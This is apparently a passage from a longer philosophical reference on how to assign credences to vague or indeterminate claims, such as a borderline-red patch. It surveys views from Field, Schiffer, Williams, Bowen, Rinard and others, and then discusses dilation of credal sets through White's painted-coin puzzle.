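Suppose someone with normal sight is looking, in good light, at a patch of colour halfway between red and orange. How confident should they be that the patch is red? The labelled set for the diamond does not settle this, because it gives a probability on each precisification but leaves open what someone who knows them all should believe. Williams begins *Decision making under indeterminacy* with such a patch and finds little consensus among philosophers, even though the question is mundane.

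A second case, from Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, makes the proposed answers easier to compare. A bag holds one patch, which is equally likely to be the borderline patch or a clearly red one. Opening the bag would show which patch is inside, but not settle whether the borderline patch is red. If a precisification counts the borderline patch as red, the probability that the bag holds a red patch is 1. If it does not, the probability is 0.5. The labelled set is therefore {0, 1} for the borderline patch and {0.5, 1} for the bag.

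### Rejecting both answers

The philosopher Hartry Field thinks it is misguided even to speculate about whether a borderline patch is red. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), he proposes that a person's degrees of belief should reflect this by being low both for the claim that the patch is red and for the claim that it is not.

Field contrasts borderline cases with questions that have an answer nobody can find. Physics may prevent us from ever learning some details of a black hole's interior, but there can still be a fact about them, and someone could sensibly assign a probability of 0.5 to each of two possibilities. Field thinks the epistemic theory of vagueness mistakenly treats borderline cases the same way. He argues that science needs to distinguish between a fact we can't learn and the absence of a fact. For example, Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody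 could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify.

To calculate the degrees of belief, Field starts with an ordinary probability function *P* for a language that contains the word "determinately". The person's degree of belief in a claim *A* is then

*Q*(*A*) = *P*(determinately *A*).

*P* is only a device for the calculation and does not describe anyone's opinion. If it gives a probability of *q* to the patch being a borderline case, the degrees of belief in "red" and "not red" add up to 1 − *q*. For the patch the person is looking at, *q* is 1, so both are 0. For the bag, *q* is 0.5, "red" gets 0.5 and "not red" gets 0. "The patch is red or not red" gets 1 in both cases, since it is determinately true. If the person is sure that nothing is indeterminate, *Q* is an ordinary probability function.

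*Q*(*A*) is the lower number in Lawry's belief pair, and Field mentions that one could also report the interval from *Q*(*A*) to 1 − *Q*(not *A*). This interval would be [0, 1] for the patch and [0.5, 1] for the bag. But ignorance can also produce [0, 1], since the credal set for a coin of unknown bias gives heads and tails each a lower probability of 0.

Field considers this worry and replies that the lower probabilities of a credal set often break a law that *Q* obeys:

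*Q*(*B* or *C*) ≥ *Q*(*B*) + *Q*(*C*) − *Q*(*B* and *C*).

For example, suppose we know that two coins are each fair, but a hidden mechanism may link them. Heads has a lower probability of 1/2 for each coin. "Both land heads" has a lower probability of 0, because the coins might always land on opposite sides. "At least one lands heads" has a lower probability of 1/2, because the coins might always match, whereas the law would require 1. This difference between ignorance and indeterminacy appears only when we compare several claims, so someone who heard only the two numbers for one coin and the two numbers for one patch could not tell which was which.

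Many philosophers find it hard to accept that a person should disbelieve both answers. Santorio and Williams (2022), in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, call this view rejectionism and point out that it fits some kinds of indeterminacy very badly. On one view of time, it is indeterminate today whether I will catch a train this afternoon, but I would normally be uncertain about catching it, not convinced that I won't. (If Field's answer is the interval [0, 1], it counts as rejectionism only if every interval that starts at 0 represents minimal confidence. Most people who use intervals would call [0, 1] agnostic.)

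But Santorio and Williams also prove that rejectionism follows from a principle most of its opponents would find plausible. The principle, which they call Certainty, is that anyone certain of a claim should also be certain that it is determinate. It would be strange to bet on "red" at any odds while suspecting that the patch was not determinately red.

Suppose someone gives "The patch is red" a credence above 0 and then learns only that it is true. They are now certain that the patch is red and so, by Certainty, that it is determinately red. But if learning one claim makes a person certain of a second, they must already have given the second at least as much credence as the first, so this person's earlier credence in "determinately red" was at least as high as in "red". Someone who knows that the patch is borderline gives "determinately red" a credence of 0, so they must give "red" a credence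 of 0 too.

The bag example shows what a person must give up to avoid this conclusion. Suppose they have a credence of 0.5 that the borderline patch is red. Their credence that the bag holds a red patch is then 0.75, and their credence that it holds a determinately red one is 0.5. When they learn that the patch is red, they raise the second credence to 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. They are now certain that the patch is red but still give a credence of 1/3 to its being borderline, which Certainty forbids.

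One could deny that anyone can learn only that the patch is red. According to Santorio and Williams, Michael Caie has shown that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, Certainty is equivalent to the claim that people can learn only perfectly determinate things. That claim is controversial, since perception and testimony seem to give us much vague information, but it is less strange than it sounds. If a friend looks into the bag and calls out "It's red", the listener strictly learns that the friend said those words, which is about as determinate as a fact can be. The friend is also more likely to say them about a clearly red patch than about a borderline one.

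### A separate kind of partial belief

Stephen Schiffer agrees with Field that 0.5 is a poor description of the person's attitude, but he does not think the person should reject both answers. He thinks someone who looks at the patch feels pulled towards both "red" and "not red", and does not think the truth lies determinately on either side. He calls this attitude vagueness-related partial belief, and distinguishes it from standard partial belief, which is the attitude we have to how a coin will land before it is tossed.

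MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, illustrates the difference with two coins. If two people each toss a fair coin, our credence that the first lands heads and the second lands tails should be 0.25. But suppose the first coin is borderline shiny, the second is borderline old, and we half-believe that each description applies. It doesn't seem irrational also to half-believe that the first is shiny and the second is old. Schiffer's rule for borderline claims gives a conjunction the smaller of the two degrees of belief, which here is 0.5.

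A person can have both kinds of partial belief in the same claim. The standard and vagueness-related beliefs in a claim and its negation, four numbers in all, should add up to 1. For the patch, the person has a vagueness-related belief of 0.5 in "red" and 0.5 in "not red", with no standard belief in either. For the bag, the person has a standard belief of 0.5 in "red", which comes from the clearly red patch. The remaining 0.5 is vagueness-related belief, with 0.25 in "red" and 0.25 in "not red". Schiffer's description of the bag therefore separates ignorance from indeterminacy, which the single number 0.75 does not.

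Schiffer's rules lose the penumbral connections that Fine's theory was designed to keep. MacFarlane shows this with an example adapted from the philosopher Rosanna Keefe, in which Tek is taller than Tim and both are borderline tall. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.5 that Tek is tall and to degree 0.4 that Tim is. "Tek is not tall" then also gets 0.5, so "Tim is tall and Tek is not" gets 0.4, the same as "Tim and Tek are both tall", even though Tim cannot be tall if Tek, who is taller, is not.

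The rules also conflict when the two kinds of belief occur together. Suppose each of two independent claims has a standard belief of 0.3 and a vagueness-related belief of 0.3, and its negation has 0.2 of each kind. By Schiffer's rules, the conjunction gets a standard belief of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and a vagueness-related belief of 0.3. The conjunction's negation gets a standard belief of 0.36 and a vagueness-related belief of 0.2. The four numbers add up to 0.95 instead of 1. MacFarlane still thinks two dimensions of belief are a promising idea, and the bag example supports him. But Schiffer defines vagueness-related belief by the rules it should follow, so without consistent rules it is unclear what the attitude is.

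### Degrees of truth and degrees of determinacy

Nicholas Smith thinks one kind of credence is enough. In his view, truth comes in degrees, and a degree of belief is an expected truth value. According to Williams's review *Nicholas JJ Smith* (2011), Smith holds that a word is vague when it is always almost equally true of things that are very similar in the relevant respects. "This is red" therefore becomes gradually less true as the shades on a paint card change from red to orange. If it is half true of our patch, the person should believe it to degree 0.5. For the bag, the expected truth value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

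In *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, Keefe (2016) argues that this account fails, and that we should not expect a theory of vagueness to provide a single detailed rule for belief. How a word gets its meaning is a separate question from what happens in the mind of someone who meets a borderline case. Tek and Tim are also a problem for any theory on which a conjunction's degree of truth depends only on the degrees of its parts.

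A measure of precisifications avoids that problem. David Lewis, Hans Kamp and Dorothy Edgington have each suggested versions of this idea. On this view, a claim's degree of determinacy is the proportion of precisifications that make it true, and a person's credence in the claim should equal that proportion. If half of the admissible boundaries between red and orange put the patch on the red side, the person's credence that it is red should be 0.5. "Tim is tall and Tek is not" is true on no precisification, so credence in it should be 0.

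The numbers obey the ordinary laws of probability, but this means the patch gets the same 0.5 as a coin toss, and the bag gets the same 0.75 as an urn in which three of four marbles are red. The proportions also depend on which precisifications we count. If we list form and material, a recut diamond is the same diamond on one of two precisifications, which gives a degree of determinacy of 1/2. If we add the strict reading, the degree falls to 1/3, although the diamond hasn't changed and the people who wanted a credence have learned nothing new about it.

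### Taking one side

Williams argues against the compromise of 0.75. He defends what he calls sincere classicism, the view that one precisification is correct but it is indeterminate which. "The patch is red" is therefore either true or false, though neither determinately true nor determinately false. He combines this view with the principle that rational credences are expectations of truth value, a principle he takes to hold on every precisification.

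If the correct precisification counts the borderline patch as red, both patches that could be in the bag are red and the right credence is 1. If it does not, the right credence is 0.5. Williams concludes that 0.75 is "definitely wrong" because it is not the right credence in either case. An epistemicist who was unsure where the hidden boundary lay could reasonably give the two possibilities equal weight and arrive at 0.75. So whether 0.75 is reasonable here depends on whether theUNCERTAINTY comes from ignorance or indeterminacy. Williams's conclusion also supports leaving the convex hull out of a labelled set, since the hull of {0.5, 1} contains 0.75.

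Suppose George is certain that the bag holds a red patch, while Ringo has credence 0.5 that it does. According to Williams, one of them is right, but it is indeterminate which, and someone who takes no side on indeterminate questions has no basis for criticising either. Williams calls both credences "weakly permissible".

But George is certain that the patch is red while thinking it as likely as not to be a borderline case, which breaks the Certainty principle. He also has to admit that nothing he knows favours his answer over Ringo's. Williams accepts that people who take a side have no grounds for doing so.

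David Barnett recommends that a person try to avoid taking sides by making the belief as indeterminate as the colour. The person should believe that the patch is red on exactly those precisifications on which it is red, so it is indeterminate whether the person believes it. Williams doubts that anyone could follow this advice. It is unclear what behaviour would show that someone had such a belief, or how anyone could coordinate the state of their brain with the redness of objects, the baldness of men and every other vague matter.

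Action poses a further problem. On some precisifications of "red", someone who wants only red things should take the patch, and on others they should leave it, but nobody can take a patch indeterminately. Whatever they do, they should be willing to say that they acted rationally. Barnett's rule would forbid them to say so, because whether they acted rationally is also indeterminate.

Williams suspects that the demand for indeterminate beliefs comes from picturing an ideal believer who determinately believes all and only the truths. Classicism doesn't require such a believer. If there are only two precisifications, and John believes everything true on one while Paul believes everything true on the other, then it is determinate that one of them has exactly the right beliefs, although neither of them determinately does.

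These are good objections to indeterminacy in the mind, but they do not apply to a labelled set of probabilities. The person does not have to match a brain state to each meaning of "red", because the report explicitly pairs each meaning with a probability, "1 if the boundary includes this shade, 0 if it does not".

Williams later suggested that indeterminacy is normatively silent, meaning that no rule determines what people should believe about a claim they know to be indeterminate. This would explain why people react so differently to different kinds of indeterminacy, and why philosophers have been unable to agree about borderline cases. On this view, a person may give any credence to the patch being red. If that credence is *x*, consistency would presumably require a credence of 0.5 + 0.5*x* for the bag, which could be anything from 0.5 to 1, including the 0.75 that his earlier argument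 excluded.

But the lack of agreement is weak evidence for silence, because philosophers also disagree about many questions that have answers. And if people react differently to the open future and to borderline red because these are different phenomena, each might have its own rule.

### Sets for indeterminate attitudes

Bowen (2023), in *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences*, develops the idea of normative silence into a position she calls modest pluralism. She agrees that no single attitude toward an indeterminate claim is the right one, but she still requires attitudes to obey the laws of probability. Normative silence therefore applies only to the choice among attitudes that these laws permit. She represents a determinate attitude by a set of credence functions and an indeterminate attitude by a set of such sets, each an admissible way of making the person's attitude precise.

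For the claim "The patch is red", a person could have the credal set {0, 1} or the set of sets {{0}, {1}}. The two differ in how the person's confidence in that claim compares with their confidence in "This fair coin will land heads". Bowen, following Mark Kaplan, reads credal sets as records of comparisons between claims. On this kind of reading, as Rinard (2017) describes it in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, a person whose credence functions rank two claims differently is neither more confident of one than the other nor equally confident of both. So with {0, 1}, it is determinately false that the person is more confident of red than of heads, and determinately false that they are less confident. With {{0}, {1}}, the person is determinately either more or less confident of red than of heads, but it is indeterminate which.

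The second attitude is hard to distinguish from the one Barnett recommends, so Williams's questions about behaviour apply to it too. Bowen has a partial defence, because she permits this attitude but does not require it.

Two layers are also useful if we interpret them differently. We could write the two consultants' opinions about the diamond as {{0.5, 0.6}, {0.6, 0.9}}, with one inner set for each precisification of "the same diamond". The numbers within each inner set differ because the consultants disagree about the facts. The outer layer then describes the meaning of "the same diamond", whereas in Bowen's account it describes the person's attitude.

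The opposite approach is to do without credal sets. Mahtani argues in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* that the word "credence" is itself vague. Her example is the claim that her neighbour has at least one tin of sardines in the kitchen cupboard. Someone forced to name a betting rate for this claim might say 0.352 but could just as easily have said 0.353, whereas they would say 0.5 every time for a fair coin landing heads.

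Mahtani compares credence with resting heart rate. Your heart would beat at slightly different rates if you rested in a warm room or a cool one, sitting up or lying down, so no exact number is definitely your resting heart rate. It would be odd to deny that you have one, since a doctor can ask for it and use the answer, so she says it is vague which number it is. Each precisification of the language assigns you one exact rate and, in the same way, one exact credence about the sardines. So "You have a precise credence" is true on every precisification, though no particular number is your credence on all of them.

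This makes it easy to compare people's confidence. "Ann is more confident about the sardines than Bob" is determinately true if Ann's number is higher than Bob's on every precisification. Defenders of credal sets need a further rule for such comparisons, because no member of Ann's set corresponds to any particular member of Bob's.

But whether the neighbour has a tin of sardines is a determinate matter. Mahtani's theory is about what it means to attribute a credence to someone, not which credences are appropriate for the person looking at the patch, so it could be combined with nearly any of the other answers. It is also compatible with the labelled set for the diamond, which contains more than one number because "the diamond" is vague, not because "credence" is.

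Applied to the patch and the bag, these views would have a person report the following.

| View | "The patch is red" | "The bag holds a red patch" |
|---|---|---|
| Field's rejection | 0, and 0 for "not red" | 0.5, and 0 for "not red" |
| Schiffer's two kinds of belief | Vagueness-related 0.5 | Standard 0.5 and vagueness-related 0.25 |
| Smith's degrees of truth, or degrees of determinacy | 0.5 | 0.75 |
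| Williams's classicism | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0.5, but nothing in between |
| Barnett's indeterminate belief | Indeterminate whether 1 or 0 | Indeterminate whether 1 or 0.5 |
| Normative silence | Any credence | Any credence from 0.5 to 1 |
| Bowen's sets | For example {0, 1} or {{0}, {1}} | For example {0.5, 1} or {{0.5}, {1}} |
| Mahtani's vague "credence" | Probably no definite number | Probably no definite number, but at least 0.5 |

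Smith's answer and the degree of determinacy are the easiest to use, but they don't distinguish ignorance from indeterminacy. Most of the other views do in some form, and several do so by using 0.5 and 1 for the bag, the same two numbers as in the labelled set. One can accept the labelled set without deciding which of these views is right, because it gives what follows from each meaning of "red", not how strongly anyone should believe the claim.

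### The endpoint objection

Rinard illustrates a difficulty for credal sets with the claim that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow. No exact number seems to be your credence in this claim, so a defender of credal sets replaces the number with an interval. But the interval has exact endpoints, and choosing 0.0001, 0.00009 or 0.000121 as the upper one seems as arbitrary as choosing a single number for your credence.

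She connects this with vagueness by comparing the clover with coins of known bias. You are clearly more confident that a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads will land heads than that you will find the clover. If we lower the chance of heads little by little, it eventually stops being clear that you are more confident about the coin. An exact upper endpoint would mean this happens at one precise number. Supervaluationism has the same problem with "tall", because it draws an exact line around the admissible cut-offs.

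A strip of 100 shades, from clearly red at shade 1 to clearly orange at shade 100, shows the effect on a labelled set. Suppose the admissible precisifications put the last red shade anywhere from 40 to 60. Shade 40 is red on all of them, so "This shade is red" gets {1}. Shade 41 is red on all but one, so it gets {0, 1}. The answer changes from complete agreement to complete disagreement between two shades that nobody can tell apart.

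One reply is to add another level. If the range of admissible boundaries is unclear, we could use several ranges, with lower limits from 38 to 42. Shade 40 then gets {{1}, {0, 1}}, because it is determinately red on some ranges and borderline on others. But shade 38 gets {{1}} and shade 39 gets {{1}, {0, 1}}, so there is still an abrupt change, now between those two shades.

Mahtani thinks that adding levels is worse for credal sets than for supervaluationism. Defenders of credal sets reject a single probability function as too exact and replace it with a set of functions. By the same reasoning, they should replace the set with a set of sets, and so on, which means they should reject every model in the series. Supervaluationists can instead say that their theory is correct as it stands but that its term "admissible precisification" is vague, so they need a further theory only to explain that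 vagueness.

Rinard would object that even if there are borderline cases, borderline cases of borderline cases and so on without end, we can still ask which heights are "absolutely tall", meaning not borderline at any level. This seems to bring back a sharp line. A supervaluationist could answer that "absolutely tall" is vague as well. Rinard replies that nothing can be a borderline case of being as true as possible, because a claim that is only borderline in this respect is not as true as possible. Supervaluationists do not normally accept that kind of step, since it does not follow that a man is not tall just because he is borderline tall. They would have to explain why the step also fails here, where it looks much more natural.

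In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) replaces the set's sharp boundary with what he calls a fuzzy credal set, to which a credence function can belong to any degree between 0 and 1. He describes his own credence in rain with a smooth curve that peaks at 0.8. Most of the area under the curve lies between about 0.55 and 0.95, and it falls gradually on both sides, so there is no cutoff that excludes 0.69 but fully includes 0.7. The height of the curve is a degree of membership, not the probability that a given credence is correct.

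Lyon admits that the curve is too exact as well. He chose it by setting two parameters to 21 and 6, and his evidence gives him no reason to prefer 6 to 6.1. He replies that all such representations are imperfect models, but some can still be better than others. A map reference for Mount Kosciuszko is useful even though the mountain has no exact edge. This seems right as a defence of modelling. For the strip of shades, we could give boundaries near 50 more weight than boundaries near 40 or 60, so that the answer would change gradually. But readers could easily mistake the weights for probabilities and use them to calculate an average, which would give them a single number again.

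Rinard's own solution is to stop looking for a complete description. On what she calls the minimal interpretation, an interval only rules out the numbers outside it. Both [0, 0.7] and [0, 0.5] accurately describe your attitude to the clover, and the second is more specific, but there is no narrowest accurate interval. Partial descriptions can still be informative. If [0.95, 0.96] is accurate for one claim and [0.97, 0.98] for another, you are more confident of the second.

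The drawback is that there cannot always be a settled answer to whether an interval is accurate. If there were, an exact boundary would separate the accurate intervals from the rest. Rinard acknowledges that this requires giving up classical logic, including the law that every claim is either true or not true. Probability theory would need rethinking too, since mathematicians usually build it on classical logic. These are large revisions for a theory of vagueness to require, but one can use partial descriptions without making them, because the minimal interpretation is compatible with the other theories.

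### A short list instead of a range

The endpoint objection has less force against the list "form, material" than against the shades from 40 to 60. Each precisification of "the same diamond" is on the list because people have a recognisable reason to use the phrase that way. The two are not neighbouring points on a scale, so we don't have to explain why the list stops at one rather than at the next.

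The problem of exactness recurs in three places. Any exact rule for how much carbon has to remain would be arbitrary. The system's probability of 0.6 for an untouched stone may be no more definite than a person's credence about sardines. And it may be unclear whether a further reading, such as the strict one, is admissible. The first and third problems concern the meaning of "the same diamond", while the second concerns the system's opinion about the facts, so solving one need not help with the others.

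The list is easier to defend if we claim only that everything on it is clearly admissible, not that it is complete. If two listed precisifications give different answers about a stone whose state we know, the question is indeterminate, whatever else belongs on the list. If all the listed precisifications give the same answer, the question may still be indeterminate, because a missing one might give a different answer. When the facts are uncertain, adding precisifications can widen the range of probabilities but not narrow it.

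A list of clearly admissible precisifications remains accurate when we shorten it, whereas the intervals in Rinard's partial descriptions remain accurate when we widen them, because they exclude only what is clearly wrong.

Suppose that, on the strip of shades, it is clearly admissible to put the last red shade at 45 and also clearly admissible to put it at 55. Shades 46 to 55 are then borderline, because these two precisifications disagree about them. Suppose also that putting the last red shade below 35 or above 65 is clearly inadmissible. Shades up to 35 are then determinately red, and shades from 66 on are determinately not red. A report based on these judgments does not classify the remaining shades, 36 to 45 and 56 to 65. Someone else could choose 47 and 53 instead of 45 and 55, and both reports would be accurate, since neither pair is meant to mark where the borderline cases begin.

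A person or a machine that goes through the strip shade by shade will still stop answering "determinately red" at some point. Rinard points out that this point marks an exact boundary only if we assume, among other things, that the speaker gives that answer whenever they know it is correct. A speaker who stays silent when in doubt can stop at shade 35 without implying that shade 36 is any less red.

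## A painted coin: evidence that widens the set

In the urn of ninety marbles, learning that the marble was not yellow widened the range for red from exactly 1/3 to everything between 1/3 and 1. Learning that it was yellow would have reduced the probability of red to 0. Other evidence widens a range whichever way it turns out, which statisticians call dilation. In 2010, the philosopher Roger White based a well-known objection to credal sets on dilation, using a puzzle about a coin.

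### White's coin

Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, retells the puzzle with two characters, Mark and Jack. Mark knows that Jack's coin is fair. He has no idea whether some claim *X* is true, but he knows that Jack knows. Jack paints the coin so that Mark can't tell heads from tails, writes "*X*" on one side and "not *X*" on the other, and tells Mark that the true one is on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "*X*" facing up. How confident should Mark be that it landed heads?

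Before the toss, every member of Mark's credal set gives heads a probability of 1/2 and treats heads and *X* as independent. The members disagree about *X*, and between them they give it every probability from 0 to 1. Consider a member that gives *X* the probability *x*. The "*X*" side can face up in two ways. Either *X* is true and the coin landed heads, which has probability *x*/2, or *X* is false and the coin landed tails, which has probability (1 − *x*)/2. These add up to 1/2 for every member, and the coin shows heads only in the first case, so

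*p*(heads | "*X*" side up) = (*x*/2) / (1/2) = *x*.

By the same reasoning, the member's credence in heads becomes 1 − *x* if the other side faces up.

| Member's credence in *X* | Heads before the toss | Heads if "*X*" faces up | Heads if "not *X*" faces up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Mark's credence in heads therefore goes from {0.5} to [0, 1] whichever side he sees. His opinion about *X* doesn't change, since each member still gives it *x*. The widening doesn't require total ignorance about *X*. If the members had ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6 on *X*, the range for heads would have widened to that interval.

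### When a set dilates

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman proved in 1993 that a range can widen at both ends in this way only if the evidence counts against the claim under some members of the set and in its favour under others. For the lower end to fall, some member's new credence must be lower than every member's old credence, including its own, so the evidence counts against the claim under that member. For the upper end to rise, the evidence must count in favour of the claim under another member. If the set is convex, it also contains a member under which the claim and the evidence are independent, because a gradual move from one of these members to the other passes through such a point. For White's coin, the "*X*" side is evidence for heads under members above 0.5 on *X*, evidence for tails under those below 0.5, and irrelevant under the member at exactly 0.5.

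Disagreement of this kind does not always produce dilation. If the range is already wide, two members near the middle can move in opposite directions without passing its ends. But if all the members begin with the same credence in a claim and the evidence has two possible results, dilation occurs whenever one member takes the first result to support the claim and another takes it to count against the claim.

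Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler have proposed their own characterisations of dilation, but Nielsen and Stewart's *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (2021) shows that some of them are incorrect.

### Whether the painted side is evidence

White finds it hard to believe that Mark should change his mind about the coin. Mark knows nothing about *X*, so seeing "*X*" face up seems to give him no evidence about whether the coin landed heads.

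The usual reply is that the painted side is irrelevant only to someone whose credence in *X* is exactly 0.5. If Jack had written "Paris is the capital of France" and its negation, Mark could have known how the coin landed. With *X*, he can't tell whether the writing favours heads, tails or neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares him to a group of people with exact but different opinions about *X*. They all begin with a credence of 0.5 in heads and disagree after seeing the coin, though none has reasoned badly. If a single person's opinion can be divided as a group's can, it can spread out for the same reason. Pedersen and Wheeler also think the puzzle gets much of its force from an appearance of independence. But dilation requires that Mark's evidence leave open some connection between the writing and how the coin landed.

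Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum explain the intuition differently. Mark in effect learns that the coin landed heads if and only if *X* is true, and people have poor intuitions about such evidence even when their credences are exact. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that a restaurant is open, and a reliable friend tells her that a fair coin landed heads if and only if it is open. If she had treated the coin and the restaurant as independent, her credence in heads should rise to 0.9. This also feels odd, even though no credal set is involved. Hart and Titelbaum may well be right about White's coin, but it is less clear that every case of dilation depends on a hidden "if and only if". According to the encyclopedia, Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng see dilation as a symptom of mis-specified statistical inference, not as a fault of imprecise probability itself.

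### Knowing in advance that an opinion will go

Even if the painted side is relevant, Mark can predict before the toss that he will end up with [0, 1] for heads. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires a person's present credence in a claim, given that their later credence in it will be *r*, to be *r*. The principle has exceptions, such as people who expect to be drunk or to forget things, but Mark expects only to learn more and to respond rationally. So it seems that he should adopt [0, 1] for heads now and ignore his knowledge that the coin is fair, which White considers absurd.

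Mark cannot avoid this by changing his credence in *X* instead. After he sees the "*X*" side, heads and *X* are either both true or both false, so he must be equally confident of the two. If he kept heads at 0.5 and moved *X* to 0.5, he would do the same if "not *X*" faced up, as Topey points out. Reflection would then require him to start with 0.5 for *X*, so his credence in *X* would never have been imprecise.

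James Joyce answers that Mark can predict the range of his later credences in heads, but not which belief state he will be in. If "*X*" faces up, each member's credence in heads equals its credence in *X*. If "not *X*" faces up, its credences in heads and *X* add up to 1. So the members that give heads a high credence in one case give it a low credence in the other, and there is "no single belief state for heads that you will inhabit whatever you learn". Each member also satisfies Reflection on its own, since 0.5 is the average of *x* and 1 − *x*.

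Topey thinks this difference between the two outcomes is irrelevant. He imagines Mark on the morning after a party, with a credence of 0.3 that Amanda was there, 0.7 that Becky was and 0.7 that Carl was. Jill promises to tell him tomorrow either that Amanda and Becky were both present or both absent, or that the same is true of Amanda and Carl. Either way, Topey says, Mark will have a credence of 0.5 that Amanda was there. The two later states differ, because one links Amanda with Becky and the other links her with Carl, but Mark should plainly move to 0.5 today. Topey asks why it should matter more that one later state links heads with *X* and the other links it with "not *X*".

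One answer is that Mark has to change his credence in the party case for arithmetical reasons. A present credence must equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities, and no average of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.3. With the painted coin, every member of the set satisfies this rule, so there is a conflict only if we treat the range as another credence that must also satisfy it.

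Topey also doubts that the identity of a credal set's members can matter so much, because the set is an abstract model of a messier state of mind and its members are nothing more than the numbers they assign. He supports this with a proof that Joyce must accept a strange conclusion. Mark's attitude to heads matches his attitude to *X* when one side faces up and his attitude to "not *X*" when the other does. The toss teaches him nothing about *X*, so if his attitude to heads depends on which side faces up, his attitudes to *X* and to "not *X*" must have been different all along, although he had no evidence about either.

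A defender of credal sets can accept this conclusion. If Mark had the same attitude to *X* and "not *X*", he would regard them as equally likely, and he does not. He suspends judgement about which is likelier, and a member of his set that gives 0.8 to *X* gives 0.2 to "not *X*". Topey can still ask what this amounts to in Mark's mind, and the only obvious answer is the comparisons Mark is and isn't willing to make.

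These comparisons are enough to produce the puzzle. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, drop numerical credences and assume only that people can be at least as confident of one claim as of another. In place of *X*, they use a second coin of unknown bias, black on one side and grey on the other. A person is equally confident that the first coin will land heads and that it will land tails, but makes no comparison between black and grey. Then the person learns that the first coin landed heads if and only if the second landed black.

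Suppose the person stays equally confident of heads and tails after getting the new evidence. Heads is now possible only together with black, and tails only together with grey, so the person must have been equally confident of "heads and black" and "tails and grey" from the start. Adding "heads and grey" to both sides gives equal confidence in heads and in grey, and adding "tails and black" instead gives equal confidence in black and in tails. Since the person was equally confident of heads and tails, they must also have been equally confident of black and grey, but they made no such comparison. To avoid the contradiction, the person has to stop being equally confident of heads and tails. The same happens if the person instead learns that the first coin landed heads if and only if the second landed grey.

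The proof assumes that a person who is equally confident in two claims stays equally confident when the same possibility is added to both. Eva and Stern show that giving up this assumption only makes things worse, because the person may then lose their opinion about the first coin just by learning how the second one landed.

This leaves three options. The person could stop regarding heads and tails as equally likely before the toss, which disregards a known chance. They could regard black and grey as equally likely, which treats a coin they know nothing about like a coin they know to be fair. Or they could give up Reflection in cases like this. Eva and Stern do not choose among these, but they observe that only the last guarantees that the person's judgements reflect the difference in evidence between the two coins. They also suggest that giving up Reflection is less troubling here than in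 other cases. Someone who disregards a definite opinion they know they will later hold is ignoring advice, but this person will have no later opinion to take advice from. One objection is that the later self has no opinion because they have more evidence.

For credal sets, giving up this form of Reflection seems the least bad option, because every member of the set still satisfies the original principle. Eva and Stern's more general setting has no members that could satisfy it, and they admit they don't know how to state Joyce's weaker version of Reflection there.

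### Paying not to look

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out a practical problem with dilation. It conflicts with a result that Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good each showed, that a Bayesian with a single probability function should always be willing to look at free evidence before making a final decision. Looking never lowers the expected value of the decision, and may raise it, because the Bayesian can still choose the same action as before, whatever they find.

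Suppose Jack offers Mark, for 45 pence, a ticket that pays a pound if the coin landed heads. Before Mark sees the coin, the ticket has an expected profit of 5 pence under every member of his credal set. Suppose also that Mark follows one of many possible cautious rules and buys a ticket only if its expected profit is positive under every member. He would buy the ticket now. After seeing either side of the coin, he would refuse it, because the ticket would have an expected loss of up to 45 pence under some members. Knowing this, he might pay Jack a few pence to keep the coin covered.

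No one whose credences matched a single member of the set would pay for that. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in *X* would buy the ticket if "*X*" faced up, expecting a profit of 35 pence, and refuse it otherwise, for an average of 17.5 pence. Someone with a credence of 0.5 would buy in either case and expect 5 pence, the same as without looking. Every other credence in the set gives an expected profit of at least 5 pence. The trouble arises because someone with the whole set must make one choice for all its members, and the members that make buying the better choice when "*X*" faces up make refusing the better choice when "not *X*" does.

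Any remedy therefore has to change either the decision rule or the way the set responds to evidence. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine whether a different updating rule, or a restriction on which credal sets are reasonable, would avoid the problem. In White's coin case, as long as heads and *X* are independent, a restriction could prevent the range for heads from widening only by requiring a single probability for *X*, and credal sets exist largely to avoid that requirement. According to the encyclopedia, Bradley and Steele have also suggested that part of Good's result holds for credal sets.

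### Members that differ only in meaning

White's coin example requires a set whose members assign different probabilities to *X*. The set for the diamond has two members, one for the form precisification and one for the material precisification, and they share a single probability function over physical states. The following results about such sets are original to this reference.

Dilation is impossible if both the claim and the evidence are purely physical. Every member of the set assigns the claim the same initial probability, and the same calculation updates it, so the set contains one number before the evidence arrives and one number after. If *X* is a claim about the temperature in the vault, the system has a definite probability for it, and seeing the painted side changes the probability of heads to another definite number.

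Evidence stated in vague words can dilate the set of probabilities for a physical claim. Suppose the stone is untouched with probability 0.25, recut with 0.5 and stolen with 0.25, and the physical claim is that someone recut it. An overseer hears "The diamond is still in the vault" or "The diamond is not in the vault", and conditions each member of the set on that sentence, using the interpretation that goes with that member.

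| What the overseer hears | Probability of recutting, by form | Probability of recutting, by material |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "It is still in the vault" | 0 | 2/3 |
| "It is not in the vault" | 2/3 | 0 |

If form is the criterion, the first sentence is true only if the stone is untouched, so recutting has probability 0. If material is the criterion, the sentence is also true of a recut stone, which accounts for 0.5 of the remaining 0.75, so recutting has probability 2/3. The second sentence reverses these two values. Whichever sentence the overseer hears, the probability that the stone was recut, an entirely physical claim, changes from a single value to the set {0, 2/3}.

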